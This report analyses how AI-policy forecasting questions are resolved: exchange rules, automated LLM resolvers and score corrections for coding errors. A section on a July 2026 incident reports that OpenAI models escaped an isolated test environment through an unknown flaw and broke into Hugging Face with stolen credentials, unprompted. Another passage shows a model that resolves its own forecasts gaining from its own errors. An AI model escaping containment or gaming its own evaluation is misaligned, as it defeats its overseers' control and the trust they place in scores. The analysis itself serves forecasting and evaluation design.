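The first row matters most to anyone who uses the market prices as forecasts of AI regulation. A federal copy of California's law would be the biggest US step on AI safety so far, yet both markets would probably resolve no, because requiring companies to publish a framework and report incidents doesn't limit how they train their models or what customers use them for.

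Congress has already passed something like the DeepSeek bill. The FY2026 defence act bars the Department of Defense from using DeepSeek's AI and similar products, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). President Trump signed it on 18 December 2025 (Crowell & Moring, *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2025). An earlier Polymarket question had a deadline 13 days after the signing and the same list of provisions, at least as far as Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket, reproduces it. The market still resolved no, according to Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill in 2025?*, and so did the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question.

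These resolutions are defensible. A ban within one government department isn't a ban on an application, such as customer service, and the act doesn't regulate AI developers in general. But "prohibited uses" is on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's own list of binding requirements, so a literal reader could have argued for yes. The ban fits Kalshi's 2026 rules even better, because they cover limits on US citizens' ability to use foreign language models. Most of the department's staff are US citizens, and the ban limits what they can use at work. If Congress passed the same provision again in 2026, Kalshi's staff would have to decide whether the rule covers a workplace ban.

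The last row of the table comes from the Senate's draft of the next defence act. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reported in June that the draft essentially bans using AI to launch nuclear weapons or apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". It also bans using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. If the final act keeps both provisions and the president signs it before the end of 2026, the human judgment rule alone should be enough for Polymarket to resolve yes. Kalshi should probably also resolve yes, because the surveillance ban covers language models as well as other AI. If Congress kept only the rule on lethal force, a yes from Kalshi would be less certain, since most weapons that choose their own targets use AI other than language models.

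One of these exchanges has in effect published a test case. In May 2025 Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. On Robinhood, a trading app that resells exchange markets, the contract *AI regulation becomes federal law in 2025* carried a note explaining that the act did not count because it covers only publication. A law banning people from creating such images with large language models would have counted. This note is more useful than another paragraph of definitions because it showed traders how the deciders reasoned about a real law.

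Copies of Kalshi's 2025 condition differed on what a law had to regulate. Quiver, a financial data site, had "regulating AI", with "banning them" as an example, while Robinhood's contract had "regulating large language models". "Them" fits only Robinhood's wording. Forecasters should save the rules from the exchange itself.

The two prices from June are hard to compare. Some laws would satisfy both sets of rules, so the difference between the prices comes only from laws that satisfy one set and not the other:

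Kalshi's price − Polymarket's price = chance of a law that counts only on Kalshi − chance of a law that counts only on Polymarket

The left side is 8 points, so if traders on both exchanges held the same beliefs, they must have put the chance of a law that counts only on Kalshi, such as an export ban, at 8% or more. That's possible, but thin trading is a simpler explanation. Kalshi's market had traded only about $7,100 in total and $31 in the previous day, against about $99,000 in total on Polymarket. An undated copy of the Kalshi market in Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* shows 32%, so the price moved a lot.

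### Did an OpenAI model reach "Critical" in July 2026?

Besides Tyler Johnston, Nolan quoted two experts on whether the models that broke into Hugging Face had reached Critical. Nathan Calvin of Encode said it "looks awfully like" the unreleased model met the criteria. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the incident didn't cross the threshold, OpenAI had to explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI's spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report.

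A forecaster in late July could have asked about it in two ways:

- By 1 September 2026, will OpenAI state publicly that a model involved in the Hugging Face breach met the Critical cybersecurity threshold in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework?
- Will at least three of five named security researchers, voting separately on the public evidence, judge that a model involved in the breach met that threshold?

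The question about OpenAI's statement resolves no. The breach involved two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) promised to take the results of its review to its Safety Advisory Group and a board committee under the framework. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) put earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. OpenAI had by then shut down and encrypted the prototype. Astra became the first Critical model on 1 September and had no part in the breach, so OpenAI had not designated the prototype Critical before then.

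The panel would probably have voted yes on the half of the definition about new attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal, mostly because of what OpenAI had published. In OpenAI's account, the models' goal was to solve a hacking benchmark, and nobody told them to attack Hugging Face. They found a previously unknown flaw in the software that separated them from the internet, moved through OpenAI's research network, guessed that Hugging Face might have the benchmark's solutions, and broke in using stolen credentials and more previously unknown flaws.

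A panelist who voted no would point to the word "hardened". OpenAI called its test environment "highly isolated", which suggests that escaping it was hard. But OpenAI explained why Astra was Critical by citing attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. By that standard, a package server and a website for sharing models may not count as hardened.

If the panel votes yes, a forecaster who was 80% confident that the models were Critical scores 0.04 on the panel's question and 0.64 on the one about OpenAI's statement. Both resolutions would be correct because the questions measure different things. A company can be slow to apply its own label, and a forecaster who accurately predicts the delay understands the company but not necessarily the model.

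The question writer should name the panelists before any relevant event occurs, because reporters tend to call people with strong views. Calvin and Johnston, for example, had both disputed OpenAI's reading of the same framework in February. The panelists should also vote late, since a vote in July would have missed the assessment of the models' behaviour that METR and Redwood Research had agreed to publish.

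A third possible answer appeared on 7 August, when OpenAI announced that it could not "rule out" that Astra was Critical. Small differences in wording now change the date on which a question resolves yes:

| Condition | First met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI can't rule out that one of its models is Critical | 7 August 2026 |
| OpenAI designates one of its models Critical | 1 September 2026 |
| OpenAI designates a model from the breach Critical | Not by 1 September 2026 |

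The question "Will OpenAI treat a model as Critical by 31 August?" could therefore resolve either way. OpenAI was already pausing work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements, which looks like treating it as Critical, but the designation came a day after the deadline. In February, OpenAI had used similar language about GPT-5.3-Codex and the High level. Anyone writing a question about these thresholds should state whether precautionary treatment counts.

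### Who decides

On Kalshi, the exchange's staff write and apply the rules. This is quick, and staff can explain a ruling in advance, as they did in the note on the TAKE IT DOWN Act. But they also have to make very literal judgments. Bloomberg Law's *Prediction Markets Face a Growing Problem With Language Rules* (2026) uses a Kalshi market on what an announcer would say during a college football game as an example of a wider problem. Traders had bet on the word "turf", and the announcer said that a player "turfs him up". An AI policy question about whether a company will announce a "pause" has the same weakness if the company writes that it has "held back" some training runs, as OpenAI did.

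Staff at the RAND Forecasting Initiative have more freedom, since they decide whether a law fits the "spirit" of substantive regulation when the criteria don't cover a situation. This makes absurd results less likely, but it also makes resolutions harder to predict, because forecasters have to guess what the staff consider substantive.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform without cash bets, has two ways to cancel a question. Its administrators resolve a question as ambiguous if they can't establish what happened. They annul it if the facts are clear but the question was badly specified or one of its assumptions turned out to be false. Forecasters get no score in either case. These categories correspond closely to hidden facts and unclear text. Organisers who record them separately can learn whether they need better sources or better writers. This report uses "annulment" for both kinds of cancellation.

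An expert council suits questions that need judgment, such as the one about the Critical threshold. Each member should vote before seeing the others' votes, and the organisers should publish the votes with reasons so readers can calculate how much the members agreed. Councils are expensive, and members lose interest in questions that resolve years later. The question should name substitutes and set the number of votes needed if someone doesn't reply.

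On Polymarket, an approved proposer posts an answer, which stands unless somebody puts up money to dispute it. If the dispute continues, people who hold UMA's tokens vote, with more votes for those who hold more tokens. Those who vote with the majority earn a reward and those who don't lose a little, so they have a reason to guess how others will vote instead of reading the rules closely. They can also have money in the market they are judging.

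Traders on Polymarket, for example, bet about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to Trump's minerals deal before April 2025. Token holders resolved the market yes in March, although the US and Ukraine didn't sign a deal until 30 April. One holder reportedly cast about a quarter of the votes through several accounts. Polymarket acknowledged that the result contradicted its own clarification of the rules but refused to refund the losers.

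Part of the trouble was the word "agree", since politicians often announce agreement long before anyone signs. Bloomberg Law's *Uncertain Bets on Greenland, Venezuela Test Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that Polymarket traders had bet more than $2.4 million by January 2026 on whether the US will acquire sovereignty over Greenland. That market could have a similar wording problem. If a treaty gave the US sovereignty over only its military bases there, traders would argue about whether that counted as sovereignty "over" Greenland.

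For scoring forecasters, it is probably best to have staff resolve routine questions and a small council settle disputes, with nobody deciding a question on which they have a forecast or a bet. Kalshi has a related rule for traders, which, according to the copy on Solflare, bars employees of the source agencies and anyone with material non-public information from trading. A rule like this should exclude OpenAI's staff from questions that resolve on OpenAI's own announcements, since some of them know the answer early and a few can choose it.

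### Automated resolution

Bosse and colleagues had language models resolve their 1,499 questions. The human forecaster who checked 100 of them took 13 minutes per question on average, even with AI help, so resolving all of them that way would have taken about 325 hours.

Models wrote 14,073 draft questions from news articles and company forecasts, and researched each one on the web. Separate models then rated the drafts for quality, ambiguity and whether a model could resolve them. Only drafts with the top rating on all three were kept, and about one in nine remained after duplicates were removed. Regulatory and policy actions were the largest topic, with 337 questions. All the questions resolved between October and December 2025.

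In January 2026, three copies of an agent running on Gemini 3 Pro, one of them with a different prompt, looked up the answer to each question. If they disagreed, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 decided the answer. The system resolved 436 questions as yes and 1,058 as no, and annulled 5.

The hand check found four errors in 100 questions. One was wrongly resolved yes, one was wrongly resolved no, and two should have been annulled. Adding one imaginary error and one imaginary success to the sample, a standard correction for small numbers, gives an error rate of 5/102, or 4.9%, with a 95% interval of 1.6% to 9.8%. Across the whole set, that interval corresponds to between 24 and 147 wrong resolutions.

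The system was weakest at annulling questions. Three of the 100 sampled questions should have been annulled, so the full set probably contained about 45 such questions, but the system annulled only five. Claude Opus 4.5 was responsible for all five. The Gemini agents alone would have annulled none, because they tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the question allowed that source. On the road safety grants, Gemini looked at the current page, saw a "last updated" date within the right period and gave an answer. Claude either recognised that the current page couldn't settle the question or found archived copies.

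The design made this worse because Claude saw only the 131 questions on which the three Gemini agents disagreed, so a mistake that all three made went uncaught. The two agents with identical prompts disagreed with each other on 70 questions, while the agent with a different prompt disagreed with each of them on about 100. Changing the prompt therefore found more doubtful cases than running the same prompt again, and using a model from another company would probably find more still.

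Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 3.9% of their questions needed annulment, compared with about 8% historically on Metaculus, and conclude that their system at least matches human question writers. The evidence supports a weaker conclusion. The interval for the 3.9% estimate runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, which includes the Metaculus rate. Their questions also lasted less than three months, while many on Metaculus stay open for years, leaving more time for problems to arise. Outside forecasters who rated 149 of the generated questions before resolution rejected 12 (8.1%) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. Some flawed questions resolve without trouble because the event never comes close to happening, so a low annulment rate doesn't prove that the questions were well worded.

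Bosse and colleagues list operating search forms and reading long PDFs among the main weaknesses. Both models are now about a year old, and newer ones are probably better at these tasks. The tendency to answer without enough evidence may be harder to remove. A resolver prompt should at least offer annulment as a normal answer, and require the model to save the page it relied on and quote the sentence that settles the question.

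A set of 50 AI policy questions would take one person about 11 hours at 13 minutes each, so there is little reason to rely on models alone. Models can search for evidence and draft answers, and two people can then check every question, starting with those on which the models agreed most easily.

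## How coding errors distort forecast scores

Even after two people have checked every question, some recorded answers will be wrong. Two misclassification rates describe these mistakes. The false-yes rate, *a*, is the chance that a resolver records yes when the true answer is no, and the false-no rate, *b*, is the chance of recording no when the true answer is yes. The true answer is the one that careful resolvers would reach if they had all the evidence.

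Suppose an event has a true chance *q*. A resolver can record yes in two ways. The event happens and the resolver records it correctly, with probability (1 − *b*)*q*, or the event doesn't happen and the resolver records yes by mistake, with probability *a*(1 − *q*). Adding these gives the recorded chance:

*q*′ = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*q*

If *q*′ is the probability that an event is coded as having occurred, a forecast of *p* has an expected Brier score of (*p* − *q*′)² + *q*′(1 − *q*′). This is lowest when *p* equals *q*′, so the Brier score rewards predicting how the event will be coded.

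Take an event with a true chance of 5% and error rates of 5% in both directions. The recorded chance is 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 9.5%. Half of that comes from real events (0.05 × 0.95) and half from mistakes (0.95 × 0.05), so half of all recorded yes answers are wrong. One forecaster correctly says 5% and another says 10%:

| Forecast | Average score against the truth | Average score against the record |
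|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0475 | 0.0880 |
| 10% | 0.0500 | 0.0860 |

The forecaster who says 10% scores better against the recorded outcomes, although the other forecaster is right. Any forecast between 5% and 14% scores better than the correct one.

Meteorologists have the same problem, because spotters misreport tornadoes and pilots misreport ice on aircraft. Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, points out that ordinary scores favour good forecasts of the observations over good forecasts of the truth. They can also hide a real change in skill if the quality of the observations changes. In the example above, if better coders cut both error rates from 5% to 2%, the score of the forecaster who always says 5% would improve from 0.088 to 0.064 with the same forecasts.

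### Why rare events suffer most

With error rates of 5% in both directions, the damage depends heavily on how likely the event is:

| True chance | Recorded chance | Share of recorded yes answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9% | 84% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 50% |
| 20% | 23% | 17% |
| 50% | 50% | 5% |

When an event is rare, the correct answer to almost every question is no, so resolvers have far more chances to record a false yes than a false no. If they never recorded a false yes but missed 5% of the events that happened, an event with a 5% chance would be recorded 4.75% of the time, which is close enough for most purposes.

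Coders can easily record a false yes on questions about a rare event, such as a company pausing development. A hurried coder might count OpenAI's two-week pause of some reinforcement learning in August 2026 as a pause in development, even if the question requires a halt to all training. The false-yes rate for widely reported events is probably below 5%. But Bosse and colleagues' automated resolver wrongly answered yes to one of roughly 70 questions whose answer was no, and at that rate about a fifth of the yes answers recorded for events that happen 5% of the time would be wrong.

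The remedy that takes the least work is to have a second person check every answer recorded as yes. For 100 questions about events with a 5% chance of happening, that means checking nine or ten answers. If the second person makes mistakes at the same rate as the first, but independently, the share of yes answers that are wrong falls from 50% to 5%.

### The logarithmic score

Some tournaments use the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the recorded outcome. Lower is better. The Brier score for one question can't exceed 1, but the logarithmic score has no upper limit, so a wrong yes does much more harm:

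| Forecast | Brier score after a recorded yes | Logarithmic score after a recorded yes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 | 3.0 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 1.00 | 6.9 |

Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.1%, and resolvers miss it 1% of the time when it happens and wrongly record it 1% of the time when it doesn't. They will then record the event about 1.1% of the time. An honest forecaster who says 0.1% will do 27% worse on average than someone who says 1.1% under the logarithmic score, but less than 1% worse under the Brier score.

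Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, worked out how a forecaster could exploit coding errors. They assume that true chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that a fixed share of recorded answers is flipped. If that share is 5%, a forecaster who knows every true chance gets an average log loss of 0.550 by reporting them honestly and 0.545 by never going below 9% or above 91%. Reporting *q*′, the chance that the recorded answer is yes, lowers the loss slightly further, to 0.543. The gains are small because few questions in this example have extreme chances. They would be larger in a set made up mostly of rare events.

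### Correcting the score

If the organisers know *a* and *b*, they can remove the bias. Let *z* be the recorded outcome, 1 or 0. Because *z*² equals *z*, the Brier score can be written as

(*p* − *z*)² = *p*² + (1 − 2*p*)*z*

The correction replaces *z* with

*z*\* = (*z* − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

If the true answer is yes, *z* averages 1 − *b*, so *z*\* averages (1 − *b* − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*) = 1. If the true answer is no, *z* averages *a*, so *z*\* averages 0. Either way, *z*\* equals the true outcome on average. For any given forecast, the score is a linear function of *z*, so the corrected score is also unbiased, meaning its average equals the average score against the true outcome.

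With 5% errors in both directions, a recorded yes counts as 1.056 and a recorded no as −0.056:

| Forecast | Corrected score if the record says no | Corrected score if it says yes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.0475 | 0.9525 | 0.0475 |
| 10% | −0.0344 | 0.8544 | 0.0500 |

The corrected averages match the scores calculated from the true outcomes, and the forecaster who says 5% is ahead again. But a single corrected score can fall below 0, which an ordinary Brier score never does. A score of −0.0475 offsets the occasional large penalty for a yes that the resolver recorded by mistake, and doesn't mean that the forecast was better than perfect. Organisers should therefore publish corrected averages rather than corrected scores for single questions.

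Ferro's corrected Brier score is algebraically the same as this one. *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) gives a version that works for any score that rewards honest forecasts, including the logarithmic score. It also shows that the correction makes scores noisier, and that the noise grows as *a* + *b* approaches 1. When *a* + *b* equals 1, the record contains no information about what happened. For example, a coder with a false-yes rate of 30% and a false-no rate of 70% says yes 30% of the time whether or not the event occurred.

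### Finding the error rates

The correction depends on accurate estimates of *a* and *b*. Suppose the organisers assume 5% errors in both directions when the real rate is 2%. The correction then subtracts too much, and the forecast with the best expected score for a 5% event becomes 2%.

*Incorporating misclassification error in skill assessment*, another meteorological paper, estimates misclassification rates from more trustworthy observations or from expert opinion. For policy questions, a careful panel could re-resolve a random sample, but the sample has to be large. If the panel finds two false yes answers among 100 questions whose true answer is no, the 95% interval for the false-yes rate runs from about 0.2% to 7%, which is too wide to distinguish 2% from 5%.

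Liu and Chen offer a way to estimate the error rates without a panel. Suppose three coders with the same error rates work on the same questions. Each says yes to 22% of them, any two both say yes to 16.4%, and all three say yes to 14.59%. If the organisers know that the true answer is usually no, these figures fit only if 20% of the true answers are yes, the false-yes rate is 5% and the false-no rate is 10%. The calculation assumes that, for a given true answer, the coders make mistakes independently. If all three misread the same clause in the same way, the method counts their misreading as the true answer.

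*Replication Markets* (2020), which describes a project for forecasting whether research findings will replicate, estimates both the outcomes and the error rates from the forecasts themselves. This is useful when nobody can check the truth, but it seems unwise for AI policy because forecasters read the same news coverage and may share the same mistaken belief about what a company did.

Whatever method a team uses to estimate its error rates, it should publish the rates with the outcomes so that others can recheck old results. *CMP Random Error Estimates* re-runs two published studies using its error estimates.

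### When one pair of error rates isn't enough

The correction fails if error rates differ between questions and forecasters can tell which questions are error-prone. Suppose half the questions have clear wording and a false-yes rate of 1%, and half have vague wording and a false-yes rate of 9%. Every event has a true chance of 5%, and the false-no rate is 5% on both kinds of question. The organisers use the average false-yes rate of 5%. After their correction, the best-scoring forecast is about 1% on the clear questions and 9% on the vague ones. A forecaster who has learned which wording confuses resolvers will outscore one who correctly says 5% every time. Estimating separate rates for clear and vague questions would fix this, but each rate would need its own checked sample.

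The correction also fails if errors depend on the forecast. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) had this problem because it scored forecasts of whether temperatures would cross a threshold. A forecast near 50% usually means that the temperature is close to the threshold, where two sets of observations are most likely to disagree. The study sorted forecasts into ten groups by probability and used separate error rates for each. This keeps the average score unbiased, but honest forecasts may no longer get the best score. That matters more in a tournament, where people can adjust their forecasts to suit the formula, than in a comparison of finished weather models.

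### Fractional resolution

If three of five coders say yes, the organisers could record 0.6 and score each forecast *p* as (*p* − 0.6)². Whether this is appropriate depends on why the coders disagree.

When one or two coders have made a mistake, such as missing a document, a majority vote is much better than the fraction of coders who voted yes. If five coders each make independent errors 5% of the time, the majority is wrong only about 0.1% of the time, so an event with a 5% chance is recorded as happening 5.1% of the time. The average fraction voting yes is still 9.5%, because averaging reduces the noise from individual coders but does not remove their bias towards yes.

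In other cases the wording supports two readings. In the earlier example, two forecasters gave 30% and 70% to the question of whether OpenAI would use a model without required safeguards, and their scores swapped depending on the resolver's reading. If three of five coders took the strict reading and coded yes, recording the outcome as 0.6 would give the forecasters scores of 0.09 and 0.01, a smaller gap than recording either yes or no would produce. But this changes what the forecast means, because the best number to report is now the share of coders the forecaster expects to say yes.

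To tell whether coders disagree over evidence or wording, organisers can show every coder the documents the others found, but not how they voted, and ask them all to vote again. Mistakes about evidence should mostly disappear, and any remaining split is probably about wording.

The score also depends on the formula. Scoring a forecast *p* against the share of coders who voted yes, here 0.6, gives (*p* − 0.6)², while scoring it against each coder's vote and averaging the results gives (*p* − 0.6)² + 0.24. The extra 0.24 is the same for everyone, so rankings on that question don't change. But a forecaster who says 60% scores 0 under the first formula, which makes disputed questions look easy, and 0.24 under the second, which makes them look hard. Organisers should choose one formula before the tournament and report averages for split questions separately.

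### Annulling the hardest questions

Annulling a question, so that nobody is scored on it, biases the results if one outcome is more likely to lead to annulment than the other. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of breaking a commitment. Breaches tend to be disputed, so organisers annul half of the questions where a breach occurred and only 5% of the others. Of every 1,000 such questions, 50 resolve yes and 855 resolve no, so 5.5% of the scored questions (50 / 905) resolve yes. The best-scoring forecast is therefore 5.5%, about half the true chance.

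Leaving out unresolved questions has a similar effect. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) presents an AI forecasting benchmark that scores only the Polymarket questions that have resolved by the time of scoring. This would be harmless if the missing questions were a random selection, but disputed markets take longer to settle, so their questions are more likely to be missing.

Questions with distant deadlines can produce the opposite bias. If a question asks whether Congress will license AI developers by 2035 and the organisers score it in 2027, any answer already known is probably yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset had resolved early in this way. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could be known at the time of scoring. For most policy questions, that means waiting until the deadline.

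Organisers can also show how much annulments might have affected scores. Suppose a forecaster has an average Brier score of 0.15 on 45 scored questions and gave 20% to each of five annulled ones. If all five had resolved no, the overall average would be 0.139, and if all five had resolved yes, it would be 0.199. If a rival still leads in both cases, the annulments didn't decide the ranking.

### When similar models forecast and resolve

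If the same language model makes forecasts and resolves questions, its mistakes can improve its own score. Suppose that in five of 100 questions, a model wrongly counts a delayed launch as a "pause". It forecasts 90% on these questions and then resolves them as yes, while a more careful forecaster gives them 10%. The model's Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.01 on each of the five, and the careful forecaster's is 0.81. This improves the model's average over all 100 questions by 0.04 relative to the careful forecaster's, which is twice the typical difference between good forecasters.

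Weather forecasting has a well-documented version of this problem. GenCast, an AI weather model, learned from a reconstruction of past weather called ERA5. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* compared a version of GenCast with a leading physics-based model. GenCast missed far fewer heat records when both were checked against ERA5, but about as many when both were checked against a different dataset. Against ERA5, the physics-based model had better raw scores than newer AI models for the most extreme heat, but the AI models scored better after a correction for observation error.

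Gemini 3 Pro, which resolved most of the questions for Bosse and colleagues, also had the best average score of the five forecasting models they compared, 0.134 against 0.149 for GPT-5. Mistakes it made as resolver and repeated as forecaster probably don't explain the whole gap. For them to do so, with about two wrong yes-or-no answers per 100 questions, Gemini 3 Pro would have had to beat GPT-5 by about 0.75 on each of those questions, which would require it to predict nearly every mistake with confidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model from the same family, averaged 0.165, so similarity to the resolver was clearly not enough to get the best score. Shared mistakes could still account for part of the lead. Rescoring all the models on the 100 questions that a person resolved would be an easy check, though the sample is small.

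### How many questions it takes to separate two forecasters

Forecasters are hard to tell apart even without coding errors. Bosse (2023), in *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, simulated a perfect forecaster, who knew the true probability of every event, and several noisier ones. One noisier forecaster, whose probabilities were off by 6.5 percentage points on average, still beat the perfect forecaster in about 24% of 50-question tournaments.

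Scores should be compared question by question. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, explains that separate confidence intervals for two average scores can miss a small but steady advantage that the average of the per-question differences can detect. For events with a true chance of 5%, the score of someone who says 5% has a standard deviation of about 0.20 per question, while the difference between that score and the score of someone who says 10% has a standard deviation of only 0.02.

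Nechepurenko and Shuvalov turn this into a sample size. For two forecasts *p*₁ and *p*₂ on each question, the variance of the difference in scores is

*V* = 4(*p*₁ − *p*₂)² *q*(1 − *q*)

If *D* is the average difference in score and *V* is the variance of that difference across questions, a one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 6.18 × *V* / *D*² independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For events with a 50% chance and forecasts that differ by 15 percentage points, this gives 348 questions when *D* is 0.02 and 1,392 when *D* is 0.01.

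Coding errors change the variance to 4(*p*₁ − *p*₂)² *q*′(1 − *q*′) / (1 − *a* − *b*)² after correction. With 5% errors in both directions, the 348 questions become about 430. Rare events need a much larger increase. The table shows how many questions it takes to establish that someone who correctly says 5% is better than someone who says 10%:

| Error rate in each direction | Questions needed with corrected scores | Questions needed with ordinary scores |
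|---|---|---|
| None | 470 | 470 |
| 2% | 680 | 8,000 |
| 5% | 1,050 | No number is enough |

With a 5% coding error rate and ordinary scores, the forecaster who says 10% is ahead on average, so adding questions only makes the wrong result look more certain.

A set of 50 questions with true chances near 50% can reliably detect only an advantage of about 0.05 or more, and Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe an advantage that size as rare. Aldous (2019) argues in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* that the more accurate of two forecasters will probably win over about 100 events, but the winner among many contestants may not be one of the most accurate. With many contestants, someone is also more likely to match the resolver's mistakes by luck.

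These figures assume that the questions are independent, but AI policy questions often aren't. Ten questions may depend on one company's framework, and one misread definition could give all ten the wrong answer. If the score differences within each group of ten have a correlation of 0.2, the organisers need 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as many questions, so 680 becomes about 1,900. Spreading the questions over more companies and definitions would reduce the number needed, while adding questions about the same framework would help little.
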